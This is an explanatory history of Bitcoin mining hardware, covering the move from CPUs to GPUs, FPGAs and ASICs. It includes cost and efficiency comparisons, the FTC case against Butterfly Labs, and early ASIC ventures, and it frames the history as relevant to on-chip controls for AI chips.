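# Bitcoin mining's shift from CPUs through GPUs and FPGAs to ASICs

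## Bitcoin mining as a task for chips, and the four kinds of chip that have done it

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger of payments, the blockchain. Mining is the repetitive computation by which some of these computers earn new bitcoins and the right to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to the ledger. Between 2010 and 2014, miners moved this computation from the processors of ordinary computers (CPUs) to graphics cards (GPUs), then to reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), and then to chips that can only mine (ASICs).

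Bitcoin mining's history helps answer how long programmable chips can compete with chips built for a single computation when that computation stays fixed and valuable. This matters to people who want to regulate AI through its chips. Some of them propose on-chip controls, which are mechanisms inside an AI chip that report, limit or condition its use. A developer might try to avoid these controls by running the same work on programmable chips that lack them. The cost of doing so would depend on how far programmable chips trail purpose-built ones, and miners left a detailed public record of one such contest.

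### How mining works

*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed a system in which strangers could agree on one order of payments without trusting a bank to keep it. Each block requires computing work, so rewriting an old block means redoing its work and the work of every block after it.

Mining uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a fixed-length number. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares the output to a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the input from the output, so someone who wants a particular kind of output can only keep trying inputs.

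A miner collects pending payments and writes a block header of about 80 bytes. The header holds a fingerprint of the previous block, a fingerprint of the new payments, the time, the current target and a counter called the nonce. The miner's machine runs the header through SHA-256, then runs the result through SHA-256 again. If the final number is below the target, the miner broadcasts the block and collects the reward. Otherwise the machine changes the nonce and tries again. Miners call each try a hash, and a machine's hash rate is the number of tries it makes per second, in millions (MH/s), billions (GH/s) or trillions (TH/s).

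The target depends on a number called the difficulty. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, gives the rule:

target = 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ ÷ difficulty

A hash can be any of 2²⁵⁶ values, so the chance that one try succeeds is close to 1 ÷ (2³² × difficulty). On average, a block therefore takes about 4.3 billion tries times the difficulty. At the starting difficulty of 1, a network making 7 million tries per second would find a block roughly every ten minutes. Taylor equates that rate with four to eight general-purpose processor cores. By July 2017, the difficulty was 850 billion times higher.

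Bitcoin's software is designed to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it resets the difficulty according to how quickly miners found those blocks. If miners have added machines or bought better ones, blocks will have arrived early and the difficulty goes up.

This reset fixes the daily payout. Ten-minute blocks mean about 144 blocks a day, each with a set reward that started at 50 bitcoins in 2009, halves every 210,000 blocks (about four years), and has been 3.125 since 2024. Miners also collect small transaction fees. With a reward of 25 bitcoins, miners as a group receive about 3,600 a day, however many machines they run. As Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues point out in *ASIC Clouds* (2016), each miner's expected share is proportional to hash rate. A miner with 1% of the total would earn about 36 bitcoins a day. If everyone else then doubled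 their hash rate, the same machine would earn about 18. One miner's better hardware therefore takes income from all the others, which gives them a reason to replace machines that still work.

### Hashing as a workload

Bitcoin mining is an unusually convenient task to design chips for. The computation has not changed since Bitcoin began, so a circuit that mines correctly today will mine correctly next year, though not necessarily at a profit. Each SHA-256 pass contains 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and simple logical operations. Each round depends on the result of the one before, so a machine cannot spread the rounds of a single hash across many processors and run them at once. But separate tries are independent, so a machine with a thousand hashing circuits can test a thousand nonces at the same time.

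Hashing also needs almost no memory or communication. SHA-256 takes its input in 512-bit pieces, and the part of the header before the nonce stays the same between tries, so a miner can process that part once and reuse the intermediate result. Magaki and colleagues designed a mining circuit with no memory blocks, and their mining servers needed no bandwidth between chips. By contrast, their video-conversion design needed memory chips beside every processor, and their neural-network design needed fast links between chips. A designer can increase a mining chip's hash rate by adding copies of one small circuit.

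Finding a winning nonce may take billions of billions of tries, but anyone can check it with a single hash. Mining can therefore use imperfect hardware. A chip that gets one try in a hundred wrong loses about 1% of its output but does no other harm, because the wrong answers fail the check.

The task stayed the same while miners changed their hardware, so the period works as a natural experiment, in which events change one factor and leave another alone without anyone having planned a test. In most industries the work changes along with the machines, and a comparison of old and new equipment has to allow for both. Mining machines from 2010 and 2014 did the same job, so they can be compared directly by tries per second or tries per unit of energy.

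### Four ways to carry out a hash

A CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, works through a list of instructions. It fetches and decodes each one, finds the numbers involved, performs the operation and stores the result. A double hash takes a few thousand operations, and the arithmetic is a small part of the chip's work. Much of a modern CPU is circuitry for handling irregular programs, and hashing never uses it. Nakamoto had CPUs in mind and described the scheme as essentially "one-CPU-one-vote". According to Taylor, the best CPUs, overclocked six-core models, eventually reached 33 MH/s.

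A GPU, or graphics processor, also follows instructions, but it applies each instruction to many pieces of data at once. Games need this because they run the same calculation for every point on the screen. Mining suits a GPU because every try runs the same program with a different nonce. AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a $450 card, reached 675 MH/s.

The maker of an FPGA (field-programmable gate array) sells it blank, as a grid of small lookup tables, storage cells and wires with electronic switches between them. The buyer loads a configuration that sets the tables and switches, and the chip then behaves as the circuit the buyer designed, without needing a list of instructions. For miners, that circuit was a pipeline of SHA-256 rounds. The buyer can change the circuit by loading another configuration.

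An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, has its circuits fixed at the factory for one task. A mining ASIC can compute only double SHA-256. Magaki and colleagues laid out one hashing unit for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and simulated it. The unit occupied 0.66 square millimetres and, at its standard voltage, completed 830 million tries per second, more than the whole HD 7970 graphics card.

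The flexibility of FPGAs makes them larger, slower and less power-efficient than ASICs. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared the two by implementing a set of circuit designs both on a commercial FPGA and as ASICs, all from the same 90-nanometre process generation. For circuits made only of ordinary logic, the FPGA version needed 35 times the silicon area on average, with individual designs ranging from 17 to 54 times. It ran 3.4 times slower on the fastest grade of FPGA and 4.6 times slower on the slowest. It also used about 14 times the dynamic power, which is the power needed to switch circuits on and off.

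The programmable wiring is the main cause. In an FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the logic took up only 3.4% of the area, and nearly all the rest was there to make the connections adjustable. The wiring also delays signals, often by two to five times as much as the logic does, according to *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025).

For a task like mining, the FPGA's penalties in area and speed multiply. If a hashing circuit takes 35 times the silicon and runs at a third or a quarter of the speed, matching an ASIC's hash rate takes roughly 120 to 160 times as much silicon. The estimate is rough because it combines averages over many kinds of circuit. FPGAs narrow the gap in other applications with ready-made multipliers and memory blocks, but SHA-256 has little use for either, so the logic-only numbers are the relevant ones. Even these may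 understate the FPGA's disadvantage, because Kuon and Rose compared it with ASICs assembled from standard building blocks, while the competitive mining chips were full-custom designs, which are generally faster and more efficient.

The table compares Bitcoin mining on the four kinds of chip. The FPGA figures come from Taylor and the rest from Magaki and colleagues, whose ASIC server is a simulated design.

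| Kind of chip | Example | Hash rate (GH/s) | Power (W) | Watts per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Two Intel Core i7-3930K | 0.13 | 310 | 2,385 |
| GPU | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 0.68 | 285 | 419 |
| FPGA | Board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 chips | 0.86 | 39 | 45 |
| ASIC | Server with 80 chips, 28 nm | 7,341 | 3,731 | 0.51 |

The gain from FPGA to ASIC is a factor of nearly 90, far more than the 14 that Kuon and Rose found. This is partly because the ASIC in the table belongs to a newer manufacturing generation than the FPGA and runs at an unusually low voltage, so the gain in the last row is not due to specialisation alone.

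### What a miner pays for

Miners used other chips despite the advantages of ASICs because an ASIC is expensive to develop. Non-recurring engineering cost, or NRE, is the one-time expense of designing a chip and making its masks, the stencils through which a factory prints the circuits. Magaki and colleagues put the masks alone at about $1.5 million for a 28-nanometre chip. That adds $150 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $1.50 in a run of a million. FPGA buyers avoid this upfront expense because the manufacturer has already paid it and recovers it from customers in many industries. However, an FPGA needs more silicon and electricity than an ASIC to do the same work.

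An FPGA's flexibility is also an advantage when the work changes. In *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability*, Choppali Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria (2026) modelled the lifetime carbon footprints of FPGAs and ASICs. For a single application, the FPGA's footprint was 164% higher than the ASIC's. For five applications in succession, it was 46% lower, because one FPGA could run all five while each application needed a new ASIC. These figures cover carbon, not money, and do not describe hashing, but the reasoning still applies to mining. Reuse across applications offsets an FPGA's overheads, but Bitcoin gave miners only one application, which never changed.

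A chip's process node is its manufacturing generation, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Chips made on newer nodes generally do more computation per unit of electricity but need more expensive masks. Bitcoin ASICs started at 130 nm and reached 3 nm by 2024. But the node matters less than the type of chip. Taylor calculates that an early 130 nm mining ASIC was 40 times more energy-efficient than the HD 7970, a 28 nm GPU made on a node several generations newer.

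Miners compare machines by energy per hash, usually in watts per GH/s, which is the same as joules per billion hashes. The HD 7970 used 419 joules per billion hashes. The University of Cambridge estimates that the machines operating in June 2024 averaged 0.028, about 15,000 times less.

Total cost of ownership covers the price of a mining machine and the energy it uses, along with cooling, buildings and interest over the machine's life. Magaki and colleagues compared thousands of possible mining servers, assuming electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a working life of a year and a half. The server with the cheapest hardware cost $0.83 per GH/s to build and $4.06 to own. The most energy-efficient one needed so much silicon that it cost $2.49 to build and $4.24 to own. The server with the lowest total cost was a compromise between the two, at $1.08 to build and $3.22 to own. The server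 itself made up about 35% of that total, the data centre 38%, electricity 14% and interest 13%. Many buyers of real mining machines ignored total cost of ownership and chose the model with the lowest price or the lowest power consumption per GH/s.

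## 2010 to 2012: graphics cards and then FPGAs

For most of Bitcoin's first year and a half, people mined on the CPUs of computers they already owned. Nakamoto knew that graphics cards would be faster. *Visualizing sidechains and tabulating the aggregate losses of UTXOs (bitcoins)* (Swanson, 2014) reports that in December 2009 Nakamoto suggested that users make a "gentleman's agreement" to postpone "the GPU arms race".

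### Graphics cards

Miners held off using graphics cards for about five months. On 10 May 2010 Laszlo Hanyecz, a programmer in Florida who later that month paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, wrote on the main Bitcoin forum about mining with a video card. His method gave up to ten times the output of the CPUs then in use, according to *Bitcoin Pizza Day Isn't About Cheese and Treasure* (Harper, 2022). Nakamoto emailed Hanyecz to ask for restraint. Nakamoto argued that free coins for anyone with a computer attracted new users, and that GPUs would limit those coins to perhaps 20% of them. Nakamoto thought it inevitable that clusters of GPUs would take all the new coins but did not want to "hasten that day". Hanyecz stopped advertising the method.

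This slowed publicity about GPU mining more than it slowed the mining itself. Another early user, known only as ArtForz, wrote private GPU mining code that summer and built a small farm of cards. Swanson reconstructed the farm's growth from forum posts and chat logs. On 25 July 2010, ArtForz claimed to have mined 1,700 bitcoins in six days, about 4% of all bitcoins mined in that period. By 13 August, the farm had six Radeon HD 5770 cards with a combined hash rate of about 450 MH/s. ArtForz said the first working version of the software had taken about 12 hours to write. By 23 September, the farm had reached about 2 GH/s, enough at that difficulty to earn 30% of all new bitcoins.

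Other miners got GPU code in the autumn. Taylor dates the first public miner for Nvidia cards to September 2010. A version in OpenCL, a programming standard that AMD cards also support, followed a month later. In December ArtForz had nearly 16 GH/s, eight times as much as in September, but now earned only about 18% of new bitcoins.

The whole network made about 1.3 billion tries per second in July 2010. By August 2011 the difficulty was around 1.8 million, which corresponds to nearly 13 trillion tries per second, or ten thousand times as many. ArtForz eventually owned 24 Radeon HD 5970 cards, which even at their fastest would have supplied about 0.15% of the August 2011 total. The Bitcoin Wiki's *ArtForz*, a page written by Bitcoin users, puts ArtForz's share of the network at about 25% at one time and below 1% later.

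At that difficulty, a fast six-core CPU, at about 33 MH/s, would take seven years on average to find one block. A single HD 5970 would take about 16 weeks. That was still a long wait for income, so most small miners joined pools, which combine their members' hash rate and divide the rewards. The first pool had opened in November 2010.

The best graphics cards mined about 20 times as fast as the best CPUs because they had many more arithmetic units on the chip. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Why a GPU mines faster than a CPU*, one CPU core can do four 32-bit operations per clock cycle, or eight with newer instructions, while the HD 5970 can do 3,200. The advantage was smaller in practice because a CPU has several cores and runs at three or four times the clock speed. Still, one $350 HD 5970 was more than five times faster than four 12-core server CPUs that together cost about $4,700.

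PC Perspective's *Analysis and Conclusions* (2011) found AMD's graphics cards much better at mining than Nvidia's, and attributed the difference to AMD's use of many small, simple arithmetic units. AMD's Radeon HD 6990 could carry out 2,550 billion 32-bit instructions per second, about twice as many as Nvidia's GTX 590.

AMD's cards also needed fewer instructions for each hash. SHA-256 repeatedly rotates numbers, shifting their bits along and moving any that fall off one end to the other. An AMD card did each rotation in one instruction, while an Nvidia card needed three. One pass of the main SHA-256 procedure therefore took about 1,900 instructions on AMD and 3,250 on Nvidia. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, AMD's combined advantage was three to five times.

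Miners then tried to run as many cards as possible from one computer. In the design they settled on, according to Taylor, extension cables connected five cards to a cheap motherboard with very little memory. The cards hung above the board, powered by one large supply, with no case to block the air. Sharing a motherboard among five cards reduced the cost per card, but heat and power became the next limits. PC Perspective's own rig, described in *The Beast* (2011), ran five GPUs on three cards. It drew up to 1,067 watts, and some of the chips reached 103 degrees Celsius. Larger operations needed more power in a small space than houses, or even most data centres, could supply. The successful ones moved to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity.

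### Hashing with a pipeline

With power already a constraint, some miners turned to FPGAs, which need less of it because they hash without working through instructions.

The two passes of SHA-256 in each try add up to 128 rounds. A GPU reuses the same arithmetic units for these rounds, but the typical FPGA miner had a separate circuit for each round, laid out one after another. Engineers call this unrolling because it replaces a loop with a sequence of separate steps.

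Each circuit is separated from the next by registers, which are storage cells that hold a number until the chip's clock ticks. At each tick, the registers store every circuit's result, and each circuit receives its next input. The registers hold the 256-bit running hash and the 512-bit block of data that the chip is hashing. Each nonce takes 128 ticks to pass from one end to the other.

The chip starts each nonce before the previous one has finished. When the line is full, it holds 128 nonces, each at a different round, and one finishes at every tick. No single try is faster, but the chip completes more of them because all its circuits stay busy.

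A chip with one full pipeline therefore makes one try per clock cycle, so its hash rate equals its clock speed. The Bitcoin Wiki's *ZTEX FPGA Boards for Bitcoin Mining* gives an average of 215 MH/s for a chip running at 216 MHz.

A full pipeline was too large for many chips. Carrying 768 bits through 128 stages requires about 98,000 bits of storage before any optimisation, and the first open-source version also used about 90,000 lookup tables.

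A smaller chip could hold only some of the round circuits and pass each attempt through them several times. From June 2011, the open-source code let users choose 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 round circuits. With 64, each attempt goes through twice, and the chip finishes one every second clock cycle. With 4, each attempt goes through 32 times, so a chip running at 80 MHz would reach 2.5 MH/s. Halving the number of circuits halves the speed, so this didn't make the design more efficient, but it let people with cheap boards take part. One user reported 5 MH/s from a $149 board in early June.

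Taylor notes that FPGAs are good at SHA-256's rotations and single-bit operations, but not at its 32-bit additions. SHA-256 rotates by fixed amounts, so a circuit can rotate bits simply by connecting each wire to a different place. A rotation, which took an Nvidia card three instructions, therefore needs no logic. The single-bit operations suit an FPGA's lookup tables, which can produce any function of a few bits.

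Addition is harder because each column may pass a carry to the next, as in addition on paper, so the last column can't settle until a carry has had time to travel through all the others. A GPU has compact adders built into its silicon, while an FPGA has to assemble most of its adders from general-purpose parts, which take more space and time.

*Bitcoin mining hardware*, a post on a hobbyists' mailing list, counted about ten 32-bit adders in each round of the open-source design. Over 128 rounds, that is about 41,000 bits of addition. At one lookup table per bit, the additions alone would have filled nearly half of the first version's 90,000 tables. This estimate is rough, but it shows why programmers worked so hard to shrink the design.

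A later version reduced the problem by using the ready-made arithmetic blocks on a newer and larger FPGA, the Kintex-7, and reached 400 MH/s. That version came out in April 2013, after customers had received the first mining ASICs.

### The open-source miner and its boards

The open-source design appeared on 20 May 2011 in fpgaminer's forum thread *Official Open Source FPGA Bitcoin Miner* (2011). Taylor dates the first such code to June, but the post and its signed release notice show that it appeared in May. Taylor may have been counting from 12 June, when two contributors added versions for chips made by Xilinx, whose Spartan-6 became the usual mining FPGA.

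The first release ran on the Terasic DE2-115, a $595 board intended for teaching and development. It could reach about 80 MH/s, but the supplied configuration ran at 50 MH/s because fpgaminer didn't want to release something that might burn out people's chips.

Other programmers improved the code quickly. By mid-July a contributor called makomk had made the design faster and small enough to fit a cheaper chip. On 8 August makomk's work added support for the Spartan-6 LX150, which reached 100 MH/s and gave the most hashing per dollar of any FPGA so far. Later software from the German board maker ZTEX reached 215 MH/s on the same model of chip. Owners could load better designs onto their FPGAs as they appeared, although the flexibility that allowed this also made the chips inefficient.

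Development boards come with memory, connectors and other parts that mining never uses, so miners began designing boards with little more than the FPGA, a power supply and cooling. fpgaminer and two others made one of the first. The designer, li_gangyi, wrote in *Here's where it's at now* (2011) about soldering the test board by hand under a magnifying glass. Hackaday, a news site for hardware hobbyists, reported in August 2011 that the board sold for $440, used 6.8 watts and ran at 100 MH/s. It added that two graphics cards costing half as much would do four times the work.

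Putting more chips on each board spread the cost of making the board over more chips. The Icarus board appeared in November 2011, and by 2012 miners could buy boards with four Spartan-6 chips. The designer of Icarus later produced one of the first mining ASICs. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, sold units based on its own unpublished design. Taylor calls the company the most successful commercial seller of FPGA miners.

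Most of the board figures in the table below come from the Bitcoin Wiki's *Mining hardware comparison*. The quad board's figures and the graphics card's price and speed come from Taylor.

| Hardware | Price ($) | MH/s | Watts | $ per GH/s | Watts per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terasic DE2-115, development board | 595 | 80 | not given | 7,440 | not given |
| X5000, one chip | 440 | 100 | 6.8 | 4,400 | 68 |
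| ZTEX 1.15x, one chip | 406 | 215 | 9.8 | 1,890 | 46 |
| Icarus | 569 | 380 | 19.2 | 1,500 | 51 |
| Quad Spartan-6 board | 1,060 | 860 | 39 | 1,230 | 45 |
| Butterfly Labs Single | 599 | 832 | 80 | 720 | 96 |
| Butterfly Labs Mini Rig | 15,295 | 25,200 | 1,250 | 610 | 50 |
| AMD Radeon HD 7970 (GPU) | 450 | 675 | 200 to 285 | 670 | 300 to 420 |

The price of FPGA hashing fell by more than 80% between the DE2-115 and the quad board. The graphics card has two power figures because Taylor gives 200 watts for AMD's mining GPUs, while Magaki and colleagues give 285 watts for this model. Taylor describes FPGAs as up to five times more energy-efficient than GPUs, but the table's figures put the quad board's advantage at six to nine times.

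### How long an FPGA took to pay for itself

An FPGA cost more than a GPU to buy and less to run, so the choice depended on how soon the savings on electricity would cover the extra price:

payback in months = extra price ÷ (kilowatts saved × 730 hours × price per kilowatt-hour)

The quad board cost about $570 more per GH/s than the HD 7970. If the graphics card used 200 watts, the board saved about 250 watts per GH/s, or 183 kilowatt-hours in an average month. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Taylor uses to compare running costs, the miner would save about $37 a month and recover the extra $570 in about 15 months.

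Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of electricity. The next table shows the results of the same calculation, in months, for other prices, for the higher estimate of the graphics card's power, and for the Butterfly Labs Single.

| Price per kWh | Quad board against a 200 W card | Quad board against a 285 W card | Butterfly Labs Single against a 200 W card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 52 | 34 | 6 |
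| 10 cents | 31 | 21 | 4 |
| 20 cents | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 cents | 10 | 7 | 1 |

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Magaki and colleagues assumed for a large data centre, the quad board took more than four years to pay for itself compared with a 200-watt graphics card. Large GPU operations had the most money to spend on new hardware, but they had moved to places with cheap power and so had the least reason to buy the board. It made more sense for home miners paying 20 or 30 cents.

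The board's payback time changes surprisingly little when it is compared with other cards. The HD 5970 cost $350, and Packt's *Benchmarks of mining speeds with different GPUs* lists it at 800 MH/s and 350 watts, which gives a payback of 14 months at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Non-specialized hardware comparison* includes one owner's Radeon HD 5830 that cost $127 and made 325 MH/s on 165 watts, which gives a little over 12 months. Older cards cost less but used more electricity for the same hash rate, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

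The 39-watt figure for the quad board may leave out losses outside the chips, since it is almost exactly four times the 9.8 watts that the Bitcoin Wiki gives for one chip. Taylor also mentions 60 watts for miners with four Spartan-6 chips, which would lengthen the payback to 17 months. The calculation also ignores the motherboard and power supply that graphics cards needed, and including them would shorten the payback. Taylor estimates that FPGAs broke even on total cost of ownership after a year or two.

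The first public estimate was far less favorable to FPGAs. Half an hour after the open-source release, a forum user called gusti calculated that matching one Radeon HD 5830 would take three DE2-115 boards. The boards would cost $1,785, compared with $190 for the card. The card used $11 of electricity a month, so even if the boards used none, the savings would take about 12 years to cover the difference in price.

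This calculation was fair for the hardware on sale that day. The electricity at stake was $46 a month per GH/s, similar to the $37 in the later comparison. But the boards became cheaper, and their premium over a graphics card fell from about $6,600 per GH/s on release day to $570 for the quad board.

Another user in fpgaminer's thread, greenlander, objected that gusti had assumed a constant difficulty. Greenlander estimated that electricity was then 10 to 20% of the cost of GPU mining. If that share rose to 80% within a year, FPGAs would have a large advantage even at equal hash rates.

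Greenlander was right about the direction. As difficulty rises, both machines earn less, and the GPU stops covering its electricity costs before the FPGA does. But FPGA buyers gave up early income, because the price of 1 GH/s of quad boards would buy about 1.85 GH/s of graphics cards, and a machine earns most of its bitcoins in its first months when difficulty is rising.

The Butterfly Labs Single cost only about $50 more per GH/s than the graphics card and used a third of the power or less, so it made up the difference within months even where electricity was cheap. The quad board used less power still, but at 20 cents per kWh the savings over the Single would have taken almost six years to cover its higher price. Butterfly Labs' $15,000 Mini Rig was both cheaper per GH/s and more efficient than the graphics card. On these figures, FPGAs had caught up with GPUs on cost by 2012.

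### Why FPGAs did not take over

Taylor thinks that without ASICs, Butterfly Labs' FPGA machines would have replaced GPUs because of their lower energy costs. The prices support this view, but the machines had little time to displace GPUs. The Mini Rig was on the company's website by mid-May 2012, and the company began taking orders for ASICs in June.

For the year before that, GPUs had the advantage of a much larger market. AMD sold millions of cards to gamers, who covered most of the cost of designing them. The cards were also made with more advanced manufacturing processes than the FPGAs that miners used, which offset some of the inefficiency of a programmable processor. In the release-day discussion, gusti doubted that small-scale FPGA rigs could ever compete with AMD's costs. Another user replied that FPGAs were mass-produced too, which was true, but miners buying a few at a time did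 not get mass-market prices. A third user said the FPGA on the DE2-115 cost $300 by itself, half the price of the whole board and more than a Radeon HD 5830.

Graphics cards were also easier to get and use than FPGAs. Ordinary online shops sold them, and anyone who could assemble a PC could set up a mining rig. People mining with FPGAs had to order from small makers, and changing the design required special skills and software. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Open Source FPGA Bitcoin Miner*, Xilinx's free design tools did not support Spartan-6 chips larger than the LX75, which ruled out the LX150 used on most mining boards. Owners could load a design someone else had compiled, but they couldn't easily work on it themselves. In a Reddit discussion started by Coz131, one commenter advised that FPGA mining was profitable only for people who already had idle chips from another job.

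Miners who gave up could also sell their graphics cards to people who wanted to play games, so trying GPU mining cost less than the price of the card. Mining FPGAs had fewer potential buyers. These included people who cracked passwords, since cracking also consists of hashing one guess after another and an owner can reconfigure an FPGA to do it. In *ZTEX 1.15y boards for sale*, Solar Designer (2019) told users of the password-cracking program John the Ripper about a seller with 108 quad-chip ZTEX boards and 80 boards of other kinds.

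On the first day, a forum user named Basiley had argued that this kind of flexibility was a reason to prefer FPGAs, because their owners could adapt if the mining computation ever changed. But GPU owners could have adapted too, by loading new software.

Nobody has a sound estimate of FPGAs' share of Bitcoin's hash rate, because blocks do not record the hardware that found them and the makers did not publish complete sales figures. Supplying a tenth of the network's hash rate in August 2011 would have required about 1,500 quad boards, or 6,000 chips. The 108 ZTEX boards on offer in 2019 would have supplied about 0.7% of the hash rate that month. FPGAs could have had a substantial share, but these figures do not show that they ever did.

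ArtForz is also said to have moved on to FPGAs and then to a structured ASIC. The manufacturer makes most of a structured ASIC in advance, and the customer decides only the last layers of wiring. This costs less to develop than a full ASIC, but nobody can reconfigure the chip afterwards. If ArtForz did mine with one, fixed-function mining may have begun before January 2013, Taylor's date for the first ASIC miner.

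The evidence for it is thin. Swanson mentions both kinds of chip in one sentence and gives no source. PlasBit's *Solving the Mystery of Who is Artforz, the Early Bitcoin Miner*, a company blog post that also lacks sources, describes a plan to spend $200,000 on specialised hardware that would run at 200 GH/s. That would have been about 1.5% of the network's hash rate in August 2011, when ArtForz put the farm's share below 1%. So either the chips came later, or ArtForz never had that many. The Bitcoin Wiki's page on ArtForz mentions only GPUs.

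By the middle of 2012, the main problem for FPGA buyers was getting the cheaper machines. According to the miner mrb (2012), in *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, Butterfly Labs' backlog of FPGA orders peaked at about three months, and the company never got it under control. Around the start of November 2012, Butterfly Labs stopped selling FPGA machines to concentrate on its ASICs. It expected the ASICs to make its FPGA machines worthless for mining and offered to buy the FPGA machines back from customers.

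## June 2012 to February 2013: the first mining ASICs

Butterfly Labs began taking payment for ASIC machines around June 2012 and had delivered none by November, when it stopped selling FPGA machines. Two smaller teams in China, ASICMiner and Avalon, began serious work only after Butterfly Labs announced its chip, but both had machines mining by mid-February 2013. Butterfly Labs finished its first machine in April. At least three other projects announced mining ASICs and never delivered any.

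Experienced Bitcoin users had expected custom chips eventually. Bitcoin's lead developer, Andresen (2012), wrote on 28 June that ASICs "were bound to happen" if Bitcoin lasted. He thought the news showed that a company now considered Bitcoin stable enough to justify a large investment. Another user, mrb, who had mined since 2010, was mainly surprised that a venture capitalist had understood Bitcoin so soon.

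### Butterfly Labs

In June 2012 Butterfly Labs announced that it had venture capital from unnamed investors. mrb guessed they had put in at least $1 million. The same month, the company began taking orders for three machines, with full payment in advance. The Jalapeno cost $149 for 4.5 GH/s, the Single cost $1,299 for 40 GH/s (raised to 60 GH/s in September), and the Mini Rig cost about $30,000 for 1,500 GH/s. Taylor estimates that at these prices a dollar spent on the machines would earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins as a dollar spent on graphics cards.

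Customers placed more than $250,000 in orders on the first day. Taylor estimates that the masks for the chip cost $500,000 and presumes that orders paid for them. By November, other miners estimated total orders at $2 million to $4 million, which would have covered the masks several times over.

Butterfly Labs chose a 65 nm process, more advanced than those of the other two teams. Its chip was 7.5 millimetres square and held 16 hashing pipelines, so one chip was enough for a Jalapeno. The company promised about 1 watt per GH/s, compared with 45 watts for the quad Spartan-6 board.

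It missed its delivery date, which was October 2012 according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and November according to Taylor. One reason was heat. Bitcoin Magazine's *Avalon Ships Bitcoin’s First Consumer ASICs* (2013) reports that the chip's original package, the casing that connects the silicon to the circuit board, could not cope with the heat, and that changing it so late was difficult.

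The larger problem was that the chip drew four to eight times as much power as the company expected. In early April 2013, the developer Luke Dashjr confirmed that a working machine used 180 watts to produce 25 GH/s. Later that month, a reviewer received the first finished Jalapeno. Bitcoin Magazine's *Butterfly Labs Ships First Finished ASIC For Review* (2013) reported that the machine made about 5 GH/s on 30 watts. That is 6 watts per GH/s, while the company had most recently promised 1.2. The Jalapeno also needed two chips instead of the planned one.

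Avalon's founder, Yifu Guo, had predicted in January that Butterfly Labs would miss its power target. Avalon's simulations suggested that 65 nm chips could reach about 3 watts per GH/s at best. Guo was a competitor, and many people, including the Bitcoin Magazine reporter, had criticised Avalon for promising much less than Butterfly Labs. The finished Butterfly Labs chip used twice as much power per GH/s as Guo had estimated.

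Butterfly Labs had to redesign every machine around the hotter chip. The Mini Rig, which should have drawn about 1.5 kilowatts, was likely to need 10. The company took nearly a year to clear its backlog of orders.

Delay was expensive for customers. Taylor calculates that, at Bitcoin's average rate of difficulty growth, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and another 25% in the next three. A customer whose machine arrived six months late therefore lost about four fifths of the bitcoins it would have earned. In CoinDesk's *Jalapeno aims to spice up bitcoin mining*, one buyer said that a graphics card bought with the same $175 would have mined more than three bitcoins during the wait.

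### The case against Butterfly Labs

The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleges that Butterfly Labs had not delivered any ASIC machines to customers by 1 April 2013. In September 2013 the company acknowledged that more than 20,000 customers who had paid in full were still waiting. It announced in late November that it had shipped every order, but complaints continued. In September 2014, a federal court shut the company down at the FTC's request.

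The FTC also alleged that Butterfly Labs mined with customers' machines before shipping them, while saying publicly that it did no mining. A former marketing manager gave a similar account under oath in *Declaration of Anthony Fast*, describing how staff "burned in" new machines on the live Bitcoin network, often for 12 to 24 hours and sometimes over a weekend, with the proceeds going into an account. Staff told customers to expect delivery within two months when the company barely had a working prototype. Fast also said the company used advance orders to lock customers in, because anyone who cancelled would get the refund too late to secure a good place in a competitor's queue.

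Butterfly Labs' next product, a 28 nm machine called the Monarch, was also late. The company started selling it in August 2013 for delivery by the end of the year, but according to the FTC, none shipped until at least August 2014.

The court let the company resume business in December 2014, as CoinDesk's *Court Strikes Down FTC Request for More Butterfly Labs Oversight* (2014) reported. The two sides settled in February 2016, so no trial tested the allegations. CoinDesk's *FTC Settles Charges Against Bitcoin Mining Firm Butterfly Labs* (2016) notes that the company still disputed them. The FTC agreed to suspend the main judgment of $38.6 million once the company paid $15,000 and one of its founders paid $4,000, because they could not afford more. The settlement also barred them from taking advance payment for mining machines unless the machines were available and would arrive within 30 days.

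### ASICMiner

Three Chinese nationals founded ASICMiner in early July 2012. According to Taylor, one of their main aims was to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier of mining ASICs, since a sole supplier might gain control of the blockchain. They planned to keep their chips, run them in their own data centre and pay the proceeds to shareholders, so they did not have to build a product that would survive shipping and work in customers' homes.

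The team was unknown, so it raised money by publishing its plans on Bitcoin forums and answering hundreds of questions. In early August it finished a first layout of the chip. It then sold shares on GLBSE, an online exchange where people traded Bitcoin-related securities for bitcoins. When the sale closed on 27 August, it had sold 163,962 shares for the equivalent of about $160,000.

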